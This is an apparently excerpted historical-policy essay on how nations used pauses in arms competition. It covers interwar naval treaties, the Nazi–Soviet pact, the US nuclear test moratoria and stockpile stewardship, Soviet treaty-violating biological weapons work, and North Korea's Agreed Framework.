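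From 1923 to 1940 the fleet also fought mock campaigns at sea, called Fleet Problems. MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* dates the first appearance of a carrier, the small *Langley*, to March 1925. In January 1929 *Saratoga* left the main fleet with a single cruiser and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that the raid had succeeded and that *Saratoga* had later been lost, so the navy learned both how far a carrier could strike and how exposed it was. In a later exercise described by Naval Aviation News, each carrier worked with its own cruisers and destroyers as a fast striking force. Low budgets even helped with training. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of these exercises notes that slow promotion and low turnover let crews train to a very high standard.

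These lessons changed what the navy built. After *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, it had 69,000 tons of its carrier allowance left. Before it had much experience with either ship, it planned to divide this tonnage among five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. It built one, *Ranger*, which proved too small and too slow for the Pacific and spent most of the war in the Atlantic. When the navy received money for two more carriers in 1933, it chose ships of about 20,000 tons, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, which fought at Midway. Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019) praises the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised on ship design, for withholding judgment until after experiments, but the board had not waited long enough with *Ranger*.

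In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt paid for new warships out of a public works program, mainly to create jobs. In 1934 Congress authorized building the navy up to full treaty strength within seven years. TIME listed one carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, at a cost of $750 million to $1 billion. *Full Strength*, a newspaper report from that January, credited the bill's good prospects to the president's support and to alarm about Japan. The treaty limits also helped by giving supporters of a larger navy a definite figure to aim for. From 1933 to the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government funded 586 warships. On the day of the attack, the navy had 343 warships in service and 344 under construction.

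Learning did not replace this building. In the U.S. Naval Institute interview *Agents of Innovation* (2009), the historian John Kuehn argues that the fortification clause pushed the navy to plan a fleet that hardly needed land bases, but not to build most of its ships. The navy also learned only what it practiced. To save about $10,000 a shot, it never tested its new submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, with a live warhead. In the war the torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to fix it.

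Japan put more of its effort into ships. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the naval holiday a fiction because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, and Japan's 1923 program of cruisers, destroyers and submarines alarmed the other powers. Japan also rebuilt its old battleships. Its designers put so many weapons on small hulls that some ships were unstable, and in March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm. Meanwhile, Japan prepared for the end of the limits. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces the design of the largest battleships ever built to the early 1930s. Japan began building *Yamato* in November 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed.

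In December 1941 Japan had ten aircraft carriers to America's seven, only three of which were in the Pacific. Japan had also used the pause to learn, and the six-carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor was more advanced than any the American navy had yet assembled. When the fighting began, Japan had gained more from the pause than America had, but its advantage was temporary. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, which gave Japan a strong reason to attack early.

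The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that the fight over ratios harmed the Japanese navy. Its admirals prepared for one decisive battle between fleets, spent too much on giant battleships, and neglected intelligence and defense against submarines. American submarines later sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost. Dingman also argues that treaty and budget limits made American admirals more inventive. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, agrees that the treaty left the American navy stronger by 1941.

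That is plausible, mostly because the United States gave up so little during the pause. Congress refused to fund the ships the treaty permitted, so it probably would not have funded the prohibited ones. But the United States had 344 ships under construction in 1941, which better ideas do not explain. It could start late because its economy was several times larger than Japan's and it had an ocean on either side.

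### The Nazi–Soviet pact

On August 23, 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year nonaggression pact, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Germany broke the pact after 22 months, on June 22, 1941.

In the Soviet case, defense spending rose immediately, from 23.2 billion rubles in 1938 to 56.8 billion in 1940, according to *Interwar*. The army grew from under two million men in early 1939 to about five million by the German invasion. In June 1940 the government lengthened the working week and forbade workers to leave their jobs without permission. Factories also began producing two new tanks, the T-34 and the heavier KV, which German anti-tank guns had great trouble stopping. The army had neither tank in service when Stalin agreed to the pact, but it had about 1,900 of the two combined by June 1941.

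Trained people were much harder to supply. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's purges removed about 35,000 army officers and killed three of the country's five marshals. The army later took back perhaps a third of the dismissed officers, but it was also more than doubling in size. By the summer of 1941 about three quarters of its officers had held their posts for less than a year. The army fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and more than 120,000 Soviet soldiers died, but the war led to harsher, more realistic training.

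The army then undid some of this progress by expanding too fast. In early 1941 it began forming about twenty more mechanized corps, its largest tank formations, before it had equipped the first nine. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, admitted in his memoirs that fully equipping these corps required some 16,600 tanks of the new types, far more than industry could supply in a year. Some tank drivers went into battle with an hour or two of practice.

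The border defenses were also unfinished. After the Soviet Union annexed eastern Poland and the Baltic states, the army stripped weapons from its old fortified line and started a new one farther west. By June 1941 it had built about 2,500 concrete positions, but only about 1,000 of them had artillery. The annexed land was supposed to provide depth, but German tanks crossed it and reached Minsk in six days.

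Germany gained much from the delay. The Soviet Union sent it about 1.6 million tons of grain, 900,000 tons of oil and 140,000 tons of manganese ore, needed for steel, and received machine tools, sample weapons and an unfinished cruiser in return. The pact also freed Germany to defeat France, so that in 1941 it could send most of its army east. Stalin also attacked Finland and took territory from Romania, which drove both countries to join the German invasion.

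Stalin wasted the last weeks as well. Spies and foreign governments warned that Germany would attack, but he doubted that Hitler would open a second front before defeating Britain, and feared that mobilizing would provoke an attack. Moscow sent an alert only on the night of the invasion, too late for many units. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. By the end of the year Germany had captured about three million Soviet soldiers.

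In a radio speech on July 3, 1941, Stalin defended the pact with Germany by saying it had given the country a year and a half of peace in which to prepare. This argument has some merit, because in August 1939 the Soviet army was fighting Japan in Mongolia and had none of the new tanks, and talks on an alliance with Britain and France had stalled. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, told a party congress in 1956 that the country had had the time and the means to prepare properly, and blamed Stalin for failing to use them.

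The defense of the pact depends on what would have happened without it. If Germany had attacked the Soviet Union in 1939 or 1940, it would have had a smaller army and an undefeated France to its west. Measured by relative gain, the pact probably left the Soviet Union worse off. It may still have produced a threshold gain, since the state survived. The new tank factories helped it survive, but so did the country's size, millions of reservists and heavy industry built before 1939. Khrushchev's complaint is strongest on the army itself, because in the spring of 1941 the Soviet Union could have put existing troops on alert and formed fewer new corps without any extra tanks.

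### What a planner has to choose

Whether to build now or learn first depends on how fast the equipment is changing. In 1934 and 1935 the British Air Staff was sensibly reluctant to fill its squadrons with biplanes when all-metal monoplanes were a few years away. By the spring of 1938 the RAF's main expansion program had delivered 4,500 aircraft, but some 3,000 of them came from older orders and were not the most advanced types. The Soviet army had the same problem on a larger scale. It had built more than 20,000 tanks before the new models arrived, and by June 1941 nearly three quarters of the older ones needed repairs. Factories, machine tools and instructors lose their value more slowly than weapons, so they are the safer investment while designs are uncertain.

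A planner who prefers to wait for a visible threat needs to know whether the warning will come early enough. Waiting is safe only if

warning time > time to decide + time to build + time to train.

Britain's anti-tank gun took 61 months to get through the first two stages alone. The money for *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* came in 1933, and the ships joined the fleet in 1937 and 1938. Hitler took power in January 1933, 80 months before Britain declared war. That was enough time to design and build a gun, but not to decide slowly, build an industry and then train an army on what it produced. Governments usually cannot shorten construction by much, but they can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance what event will release the money and by having designs and contracts ready when it happens.

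Some warning signs appear years before a country's preparations are tested. A government may approve a force but not fund it. In 1923 Britain decided to have 52 squadrons for home defense, but at the start of 1934 it had 42 and had bought no aircraft for new squadrons in the previous two years. Units may also exist mostly on paper, like the Soviet mechanized corps or the British troops who still used wooden dummies for heavier tanks in the 1937 maneuvers. Another warning sign is that exercises may no longer change plans. The American navy's exercises in the 1920s did change its plan, even though it had too few ships to carry the plan out.

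## Keeping up skills and knowledge during a ban: two nuclear test moratoria

The American navy could hold exercises in the 1920s while it waited for ships, but nuclear weapons designers under a test ban can't practise in the same way, because the banned explosions are how they find out whether a design works. The United States has stopped testing twice. The first moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, and afterwards the country struggled for more than a year to test in the Pacific again. The second began in 1992 and still held in late 2026. During it, the laboratories learned a great deal about their weapons, but the factories lost the knowledge of how to make some of the parts.

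### What a panel expected in 1958

In early 1958, before the United States had agreed to any pause in testing, a National Security Council working group studied the likely effects of a ban. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the group, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the laboratories. The group forecast that the laboratories' decline would depend largely on how permanent the staff believed the ban to be. Staff who expected testing to resume could go on designing and build up a backlog of ideas to test later, but if they thought it had stopped for good, the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly".

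Bethe's group also compared both sides at a future date, which the British Cabinet had not done before Munich. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958. If both countries then kept testing, the Soviet Union would probably improve faster, because only so much explosive power fits into a given weight and American designers were already closer to that limit. A ban would therefore preserve some of the American lead. But Soviet warheads would soon be good enough for most Soviet purposes, while the United States still wanted lighter ones for missiles such as the submarine-launched Polaris. The group could not agree whether a ban would be a net military advantage.

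It also passed on an intelligence estimate that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and ran a fair risk of being caught cheating, it would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West.

### Ten weeks' notice

On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for one year from October 31, while it negotiated a permanent ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. He said he might extend the suspension year by year. All three countries hurried to test before the deadline (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

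William Ogle, who led the test division at the Los Alamos laboratory, gives the fullest account of the American side in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). He writes that the laboratories had planned eleven small shots in Nevada that autumn but fired 37 in seven weeks. Bad weather delayed one more on the last evening, and the general in charge cancelled it in the small hours because the talks in Geneva were to open that morning. The Soviet Union continued testing until November 3.

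The rush did not cover every warhead. Los Alamos had hoped to test the W38, a 3,000-pound warhead for long-range missiles, in the Pacific by October 10, but Eisenhower refused to allow more Pacific shots. The W38 later went to the Livermore laboratory, entered the stockpile in 1961–62 and left it in 1965 without ever being tested.

### What the United States let go

Those who ran the tests foresaw the problem. In June 1958 Barney O'Keefe of EG&G, a contractor that supplied test instruments, predicted that the government would tell contractors to stay ready to test at six months' notice. He expected the AEC to then stop buying anything that a supplier could deliver within six months and to insist on dismissing anyone whom the company could replace within sixty days. A budget office can use a readiness target in this way to decide what to cut. O'Keefe's answer was to restrict hiring, find other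 work for his staff and seek readiness contracts, and EG&G was still available to help in 1961.

The United States dismantled most of the facilities and equipment that its tests had required, in Nevada and especially in the Pacific. The joint task force that ran the Pacific tests weakened in early 1959 and had ceased to exist by the time testing resumed. Preparations were better in Nevada, where managers worked from late 1959 on a plan to be ready to test within 90 days, and later kept crews busy with experiments on detecting underground explosions.

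Livermore also had Plowshare, a program to dig harbors and release oil with nuclear explosives. Edward Teller, the laboratory's director, promoted it for its own sake, but Ogle writes that it also appealed to people who wanted to keep designers working through a ban. Plowshare carried out no nuclear explosions during the moratorium, so designers could work on it but could not learn from it whether their designs worked.

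Eisenhower extended the one-year suspension by two months, to the end of 1959, and then declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. From then on, nobody could plan around a definite end date or count on the pause lasting. Bethe's group had expected such uncertainty to keep the designers at work, and it may have done so, but it gave Washington little reason to pay for ships, aircraft and island bases that it might need the next year or not at all.

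### Tiny explosions as safety research

In a nuclear weapon, a shell of high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. For a full nuclear explosion, the whole shell has to detonate at once and squeeze the core. A fire or a crash might set off the shell at a single point. Designers call a weapon *one-point safe* if such an accident releases almost no nuclear energy, and they used to check this by setting off the explosive at one point and measuring what happened.

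Teller did not think such checks were nuclear tests. He also wanted to permit militarily useful explosions of up to at least 100 tons, since nobody could detect them. Alfred Starbird, the general who oversaw the weapons program at the AEC, thought 100 tons politically impossible but hoped to negotiate an allowance of 10 tons for safety tests. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, opposed even that. He argued that any nuclear yield would break the spirit of the moratorium, that no inspector could tell a safety shot from any other, and that a few safety shots would not change the balance of gains and losses.

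Eisenhower eventually approved a much smaller version, and Bradbury's own laboratory carried it out. In these *hydronuclear* experiments, physicists started with so little fissile material in a test device that a chain reaction could barely start, added a little more each time, and used the trend to work out how a complete weapon would behave. Los Alamos ran 35 of these experiments in underground shafts between January 1960 and August 1961. The largest released less nuclear energy than half a pound of high explosive.

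These experiments were the best use anyone made of the first pause. They dealt with a real danger, since bombers on alert were then carrying nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union learned nothing from them. But Bradbury was right that such work was hard to police. The experiments stayed secret, and an outsider would have had to take the laboratory's word for what it was doing in the shafts.

Hydronuclear experiments could show that a design was unsafe, but without full tests designers could not prove that a fix worked. Livermore had this problem with the W47, the warhead for Polaris, the main missile force at sea. It could not test a new core, so it made the warhead safer by filling the hollow core with neutron-absorbing wire that a motor would pull out when the weapon armed. The change was never properly tested, and by the mid-1960s inspectors had found that corrosion could keep the wire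 from coming out, which would have made many of the warheads duds.

### The Soviet return and the American scramble

The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. It fired 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton, including the largest bomb ever exploded. It ended the moratorium openly, as the intelligence estimate had predicted, but it had prepared in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July that they would test that autumn, and they could hardly have fired so many devices so soon without a backlog of designs and a working test organization. The United States had tested slightly faster in Nevada in 1958, firing 37 shots in 49 days, but most of those were very small.

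The United States resumed underground tests in Nevada within about two weeks, but resuming tests in the Pacific took nearly eight months. President Kennedy publicly ordered preparations in November 1961, which gave a new task force less than six months to get ready. It dropped its first bomb on April 25, 1962, near Christmas Island, which the United States had to borrow from Britain. Before the moratorium, the big Pacific test series had come about two years apart.

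The drops from aircraft went reasonably well, but three of the first four attempts to explode a warhead at high altitude failed. In the first, controllers lost track of the missile and had to destroy it. The second missile blew up 59 seconds after launch because dummy warheads bolted to it had drawn hot exhaust back against its tail, and debris fell on Johnston Island. The third attempt worked. The fourth missile caught fire on the only launch pad, and the safety officer blew up the missile and its warhead, scattering plutonium over the pad. Kennedy had wanted to finish by the end of June, but the series lasted until November. The foreword to Ogle's history calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

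The pause explains only part of this. In 1958, even though the organization was experienced, both main high-altitude shots had gone off in the wrong place, and clouds had spoiled most of the photography. The 1962 launches were also more ambitious. But the task force had to improvise radar tracking and safety procedures that a standing organization would have worked out beforehand, and it discovered the fault with the dummy warheads only when it lost a missile.

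The Soviet preparation gave Moscow tested new warheads and a lead of several months in atmospheric testing, but not many more missiles to carry the warheads. American intelligence concluded that September that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Khrushchev later admitted, in a passage that Burr and Montford quote, that foreign inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". The United States then carried out dozens of tests of its own. The Soviet Union used the time better where testing was concerned, but it probably gained no lasting advantage.

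### From the pause to the treaty

In August 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The moratorium contributed to the treaty. It began with a conference of Western and Soviet scientists on how to detect tests, and it gave diplomats almost three years without explosions in which to negotiate. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a broader ban, but still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. On May 1 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the planned summit in Paris collapsed.

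The treaty came only after both sides had broken the pause. By 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy would accept as few as five or six. The negotiators got around the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States had proposed such a limited ban as early as 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The moratorium had shown where agreement was possible, but the crisis did more to make the two governments settle for a limited ban.

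The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it also made underground testing routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that reflected the embarrassment of 1961. The United States had to keep up vigorous underground testing and strong laboratories, and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Even with these conditions, that readiness was hard to sustain. According to the 1985 foreword to Ogle's book, after more than two decades of steady underground testing the country had kept only a small fraction of what it would need for atmospheric tests.

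### How stockpile stewardship works

The second American pause began in 1992, when Congress passed a law that stopped nuclear testing for nine months. The United States had held its last test days earlier, on September 23. The law allowed a few more tests after the nine months, mostly for safety, and then none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton chose not to conduct any of these tests. On September 10, 1996, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), after negotiators in Geneva failed to agree unanimously, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force.

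By 1993 the laboratories thus had good reason to think that testing had ended permanently. Bethe's group had expected that belief to ruin them. Congress and the Clinton administration gave them a different job, which was to keep the existing weapons working without nuclear explosions and to learn enough physics to know whether they had succeeded. This program is called *stockpile stewardship*.

The work starts with surveillance. Each year technicians take weapons of every type out of the stockpile, traditionally about eleven of each, and dismantle them to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. They also test the non-nuclear parts, destroying some in the process.

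When they find a change, physicists have to work out whether it matters. At Los Alamos they replace the plutonium with a metal that behaves similarly but cannot explode, set off the surrounding high explosive, and photograph the imploding core with X-ray machines powerful enough to see through it. To study plutonium itself, they carry out *subcritical* experiments in tunnels in Nevada. These use high explosive to compress real plutonium, but in amounts or shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The United States carried out the first in 1997 and has carried out more than thirty since. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the CTBT does not prohibit them.

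Conditions later in the explosion are much hotter. Livermore studies them at the National Ignition Facility, which focuses 192 laser beams on a target the size of a pencil eraser and briefly produces temperatures and pressures otherwise found in stars and bombs. The facility cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first estimate. In December 2022, about ten years later than planned, it produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

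Designers use computer models to predict how an aged or repaired weapon would perform. They first check the models against new experiments and the records of more than a thousand American tests before 1992. The program's first supercomputers, in the late 1990s, performed about a trillion operations a second. El Capitan, which Livermore brought into service in 2024, performs more than a million times as many.

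The laboratories then express their confidence as a ratio. Most American warheads have a first stage, the *primary*, which has to release enough energy to set off the second. If *M* is the margin between the energy the primary should release and the least that will do, and *U* is the uncertainty in those figures, they want

*M* / *U* > 1,

and preferably well above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a primary should yield 9 kilotons, that 6 are enough, and that the uncertainty is 1.5. The ratio is 3 / 1.5 = 2. If ageing lowers the expected yield to 8 and raises the uncertainty to 2, the ratio falls to 1 and the laboratory has to act. It can restore the margin, for example by changing how often technicians replace the gas that boosts the primary, or it can run experiments to reduce the uncertainty. This is a threshold test of the kind that a planner should set before a delay begins, and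 the laboratories repeat it for as long as the delay lasts.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have assessed every weapon type each year and stated whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve any doubt. Separate teams of experts look for mistakes in the assessments. The commander of the strategic forces adds an opinion, and a 2002 law requires the secretaries of defense and energy to pass the reports to the president unaltered. Clinton also set an exit condition before the pause became permanent. He declared that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a weapon type essential to deterrence.

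The directors have not asked for a test. That is reassuring, but it also means no one has seen how the procedure works when the news is bad. Directors whose budgets depend on a substitute for testing have some reason to say that the substitute works, although a director who wanted a test could have used the letter to ask for one.

### What the money bought

The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship for ten years. Adjusted for inflation, that was roughly what the country had spent on nuclear weapons work in an average year of the Cold War, even though it was no longer testing. By fiscal 2024 the budget for all weapons work had reached $19.1 billion. Inflation accounts for at most about half of the growth since the 1990s, and much of the rest went to rebuilding factories and refurbishing warheads.

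One of the most useful results concerns the *pit*, the plutonium core. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages its crystal structure and fills it with tiny helium bubbles. Nobody knew how long a pit would last, and officials had worked with estimates of 45 to 60 years. To find out sooner, the laboratories mixed in a short-lived form of plutonium that made the metal age about sixteen times as fast, so four years in storage did more than sixty years' damage. In 2006 JASON, a panel of independent scientists that advises the government, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the plutonium in most types of primary would last at least 100 years. Most American pits were made from 1978 to 1989, so they are now 37 to 48 years old.

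That finding weakened the case for building a large pit factory quickly, but the argument continued. In 2019 JASON complained that research on ageing plutonium had received too little priority, and it urged the government to start making pits again as soon as possible.

### Forgetting how to make things

The first objection to stewardship is that people forget. An engineer who was 25 at the last test is now 59, and almost nobody still working has taken a design all the way to a nuclear test. The laboratories reply that their younger staff learn from subcritical experiments, laser shots and design exercises, and that the old tests often showed that a weapon worked without showing why. They have a strong case on the physics. But test data can expose a mistake that every expert shares, which a simulation written by those experts may miss.

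The critics are clearly right about manufacturing. When the government began to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, it needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee had last made in the 1980s. The plant had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew it had left. Engineers built a new facility, followed the old instructions and got a material that did not work properly. They discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity that the modern process removed. Solving the problem took more than a year and cost about $69 million.

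Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories and plants, makes a broader version of this criticism. In an interview in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026), he calls the science of stewardship essential but says it came "at the expense of production". He says the country "slept for almost 30 years" while Russia, China and North Korea carried on. Williams is arguing for his own expansion program, and the test ban did not close the factories. The main pit plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, stopped production in 1989, three years before the last test, after federal agents raided it over environmental crimes. But later funding did go mainly to laboratories, and the country went decades without a plant that could make pits in quantity.

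A second objection is that small changes add up. Each refurbishment replaces parts, and after enough of them the stockpiled weapon differs from the one designers tested. The W47 shows that such changes can go badly wrong. The usual answer is to keep the nuclear parts as close as possible to tested designs and the margins large. In 2009 JASON found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads harder to certify. Surveillance also matters, since inspection of stored warheads exposed the W47's faulty wire.

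### Suspected cheating and the argument in 2026

The remaining objection is that the United States may be keeping the ban while others break it. On February 6, 2026, DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020 (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had also prepared for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. He repeated an older American accusation that Russia had carried out *supercritical* tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself, if only briefly.

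According to DiNanno, China hid its test by *decoupling*, or exploding the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the rock. Bethe's group had warned in 1958 that soft surroundings could make an explosion look smaller to a seismograph. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that, according to American officials, a station of the international monitoring system picked up the signal. China denies the charge, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cites a statement by the CTBT's organization that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test.

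The system might miss a small decoupled explosion, so that statement does not clear China. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government or intelligence service has confirmed the American accusation, though it fits earlier speculation by independent experts. In Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data inconclusive. He says the five recognized nuclear powers all understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. By that standard, the hydronuclear experiments of 1960, which the United States conducted for safety, would be illegal today, and they resemble what it now accuses Russia of doing.

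The accusations followed President Trump's order in October 2025 to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. He addressed the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and some listeners thought he meant missiles (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to resume tests, and in August 2026 the United Nations warned that it was dangerous even to consider resuming them (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

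A general return to nuclear testing would mostly help countries with more to learn than the United States, which has the longest record of tests and probably the best means of doing without them. The experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States tested again, other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up. Bethe's group made the same argument in 1958, when it expected unlimited testing to bring both sides to the same level. The argument is weaker if China really is learning from secret tests. Even then, the answer may be better detection, because China would learn much less from very small explosions than from full ones, which an American test would free it to carry out.

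So far Washington has worked on detection. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off conventional high explosive in a Nevada tunnel to learn what signals sensors pick up from a decoupled explosion (NNSA, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the administration was pressing China for these visits in October. The CTBT allows inspections of suspected test sites, but only once it is in force, and the United States and eight other states still have to ratify it. In November the treaty's organization rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, as its head, Robert Floyd, explains in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

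The laboratories' substitute for testing is still growing. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, describes a private fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque. Its developers want to use it by the end of the decade to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, for new designs as well as old ones. Some supporters of disarmament have always disliked stewardship because a laboratory that can maintain weapons without tests can also design better ones.

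### Why the second pause went better

The two moratoria differed most obviously in duration and money. In 1958 the government suspended testing for a year at a time and let the test organization run down, while in the 1990s it planned for an indefinite ban and funded an alternative to testing. But even a generously funded stewardship program could not have done the same job in 1959, because warheads were still improving quickly and computers were primitive. By 1992 the designs were mature, the Soviet Union was gone, and the laboratories had a thousand tests to learn from.

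Comparisons within each pause are more useful to a planner, because they hold most of these conditions constant. During the first moratorium, the Nevada and Pacific test organizations were equally unsure when testing would resume. Nevada had a readiness plan with a deadline in days and other experiments to occupy its crews, and it was testing again in two weeks. The Pacific organization kept neither for long. During the second moratorium, the physicists and the factory staff both expected the ban to last. The physicists had a new mission and a matching budget, and they had to send the president a letter every year. Nobody had to certify each year that the country could still make a pit or a batch of Fogbank, and people learned only during a refurbishment program that it could not.

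## Watching for a rival who keeps working: weapons agreements and a ceasefire

Nobody outside the Soviet Union saw the preparations for its nuclear test series of 1961, and the moratorium did not forbid most of them. Any pause carries the risk that one side will stop while the other keeps working and gains strength from the delay. If the work is easy to hide, this can last for years. Later agreements differed widely in what they covered and in how much the parties could check.

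### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but lets them keep germs for vaccines and other protective work. The treaty set up no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union expanded its program at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug business. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* reports that Biopreparat had about 40 facilities and that the whole program had 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50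 institutes and factories under civilian cover, some belonging to the health and agriculture ministries. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which was legal and helped disguise the rest of its work.

The West got its first strong clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. The West learned the full extent of the program only from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague and smallpox, which led American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev.

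Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the Soviet Union built the world's largest and most advanced biological weapons establishment in the twenty years after it endorsed the treaty. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in April 1992, but *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the program continued under Russia at least into the 1990s. Even the defectors did not know about the highest-level decisions, so outsiders still know little about what the program was for.

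The Soviet Union therefore ended up with a large arsenal that it had lacked in 1972, including germs it could deliver by long-range missile, while the United States had none. Moscow got no known benefit from this advantage, since it never used the weapons in a war and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. But the secrecy put other countries at risk, because they had no reason to stock vaccines or drugs against weapons they did not know existed.

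### North Korea's plutonium freeze

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to concentrate the part that sustains a chain reaction. By 1994 North Korea had separated about 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs, according to intelligence estimates cited by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also had 8,000 used fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Alvarez (2020), who negotiated there as an American official, writes that the rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six more bombs.

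In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to shut down that reactor, stop building two much larger ones and leave the rods in storage. In return, the United States promised two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor was ready (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watched the frozen plants but could see little else. North Korea did not have to give a full account of its earlier nuclear work until the new reactors were well advanced. When the United States became suspicious of an underground site at Kumchang-ri, it had to negotiate a visit, and in 1999 its experts found empty tunnels.

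Meanwhile, North Korea worked on enriching uranium. Congressional Research Service (2004) describes a secret program that reportedly began in the early 1990s with help from Pakistan, which later received North Korean missiles. The freeze covered only plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised to keep working toward a peninsula free of nuclear weapons. American officials argued that enrichment broke both the letter and the spirit of the deal, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

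The deal collapsed soon after Washington made this charge in October 2002. As *Did North Korea Cheat?* recounts, the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and resumed separating plutonium. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2004 American officials believed North Korea had processed most or all of the rods and might have made six to eight bombs from them. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

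Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue that it kept North Korea from building many more nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* cites Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, who concluded that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. Supporters also said that the freeze was preventing the production of 50 bombs a year, a claim that Sokolski (2002) set out to check in *Beyond the Agreed Framework*. Both figures depend on the two large reactors, which North Korea had not finished.

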